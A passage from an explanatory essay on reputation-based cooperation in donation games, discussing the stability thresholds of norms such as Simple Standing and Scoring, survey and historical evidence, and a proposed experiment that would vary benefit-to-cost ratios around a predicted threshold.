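If observers always excuse refusals to help people with bad reputations (p = 1), the norm is Simple Standing, which has no upper limit on the benefit-to-cost ratio, and if they never do (p = 0), it is Scoring, which has no stable range. If they excuse half of these refusals, the upper limit is 2, and at higher ratios it is better to help everybody. The limit for real people could be quite different, because a neutral survey rating is not the same as a probability of one half. Still, the lukewarm approval in these surveys may not protect discriminators when the benefit of helping is large relative to its cost.

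Ratings also don't reliably predict behaviour. Tateishi and Imada asked the same people whether they would give money to each donor. Participants were more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one, the reverse of what their ratings suggest. The researchers have no firm explanation, but they speculate that some people dislike recipients who give every time. They also note that no real money was at stake.

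Historical evidence is more favourable to standing. Bolton and colleagues cite Avner Greif's work on the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, who employed agents overseas and wrote to one another about the agents' conduct. The traders agreed never to hire an agent who had cheated one of them. If another agent then cheated that agent, they did not hold it against him.

### An experiment that would test a threshold

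The rate at which participants help cannot by itself confirm or refute a stability threshold. In the models that produce these thresholds, payoffs determine which strategies spread. In an experiment, a participant who earns little money keeps playing and isn't replaced by someone with a more profitable strategy. People also bring habits of generosity into the laboratory, and a session of 11 to 80 rounds may be too short for those habits to change. They could therefore keep helping for a while even when the benefit-to-cost ratio is below the threshold. When the ratio is above it, they could refuse to help because they don't yet know how others will respond.

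To test a threshold, experimenters would have to impose one norm and vary b/c on both sides of the predicted value. A computer could judge every act by Simple Standing and show each donor whether the recipient is good or bad. Without errors, the predicted threshold would be 1, which cannot be tested from below because a game with a lower ratio is no longer a donation game. But if the computer reversed a quarter of its judgements at random, and participants knew this, the predicted threshold would rise to 2, and groups could play at ratios on either side of it, such as 1.5 and 3.

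The prediction also assumes that nearly everyone else is a discriminator. Computer-controlled players could fill that role, and the experiment would show whether the human players learn to follow their strategy. Ending the game at random would keep helping from collapsing in the last round. Each benefit-to-cost ratio would need a control group without reputations, because Bolton and colleagues found that people help more when helping costs less, even without reputations.

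An even better experiment would keep the payoffs the same and change only the norm. At b/c = 1.5 with very rare errors, helping should survive the presence of people who refuse to help under any of the leading eight norms, but not under the secondary sixteen, which need b > 2c. Ordinary generosity could not explain a difference between groups using the two kinds of norm, since both would face the same costs and benefits.

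Nobody appears to have run such an experiment. The ratios of 5 and 1.67 in the American study lie on either side of the boundary that Gaudeul and colleagues later predicted, but participants judged one another however they liked. The Göttingen experiment didn't impose a norm either, and both of its ratios lie above that boundary. Engelmann and Fischbacher used only one ratio. Andrea's doctoral thesis (University of East Anglia, 2024) studies helping games, one of which has both high-cost and low-cost players, but the thresholds for public norms assume that helping costs everyone the same.
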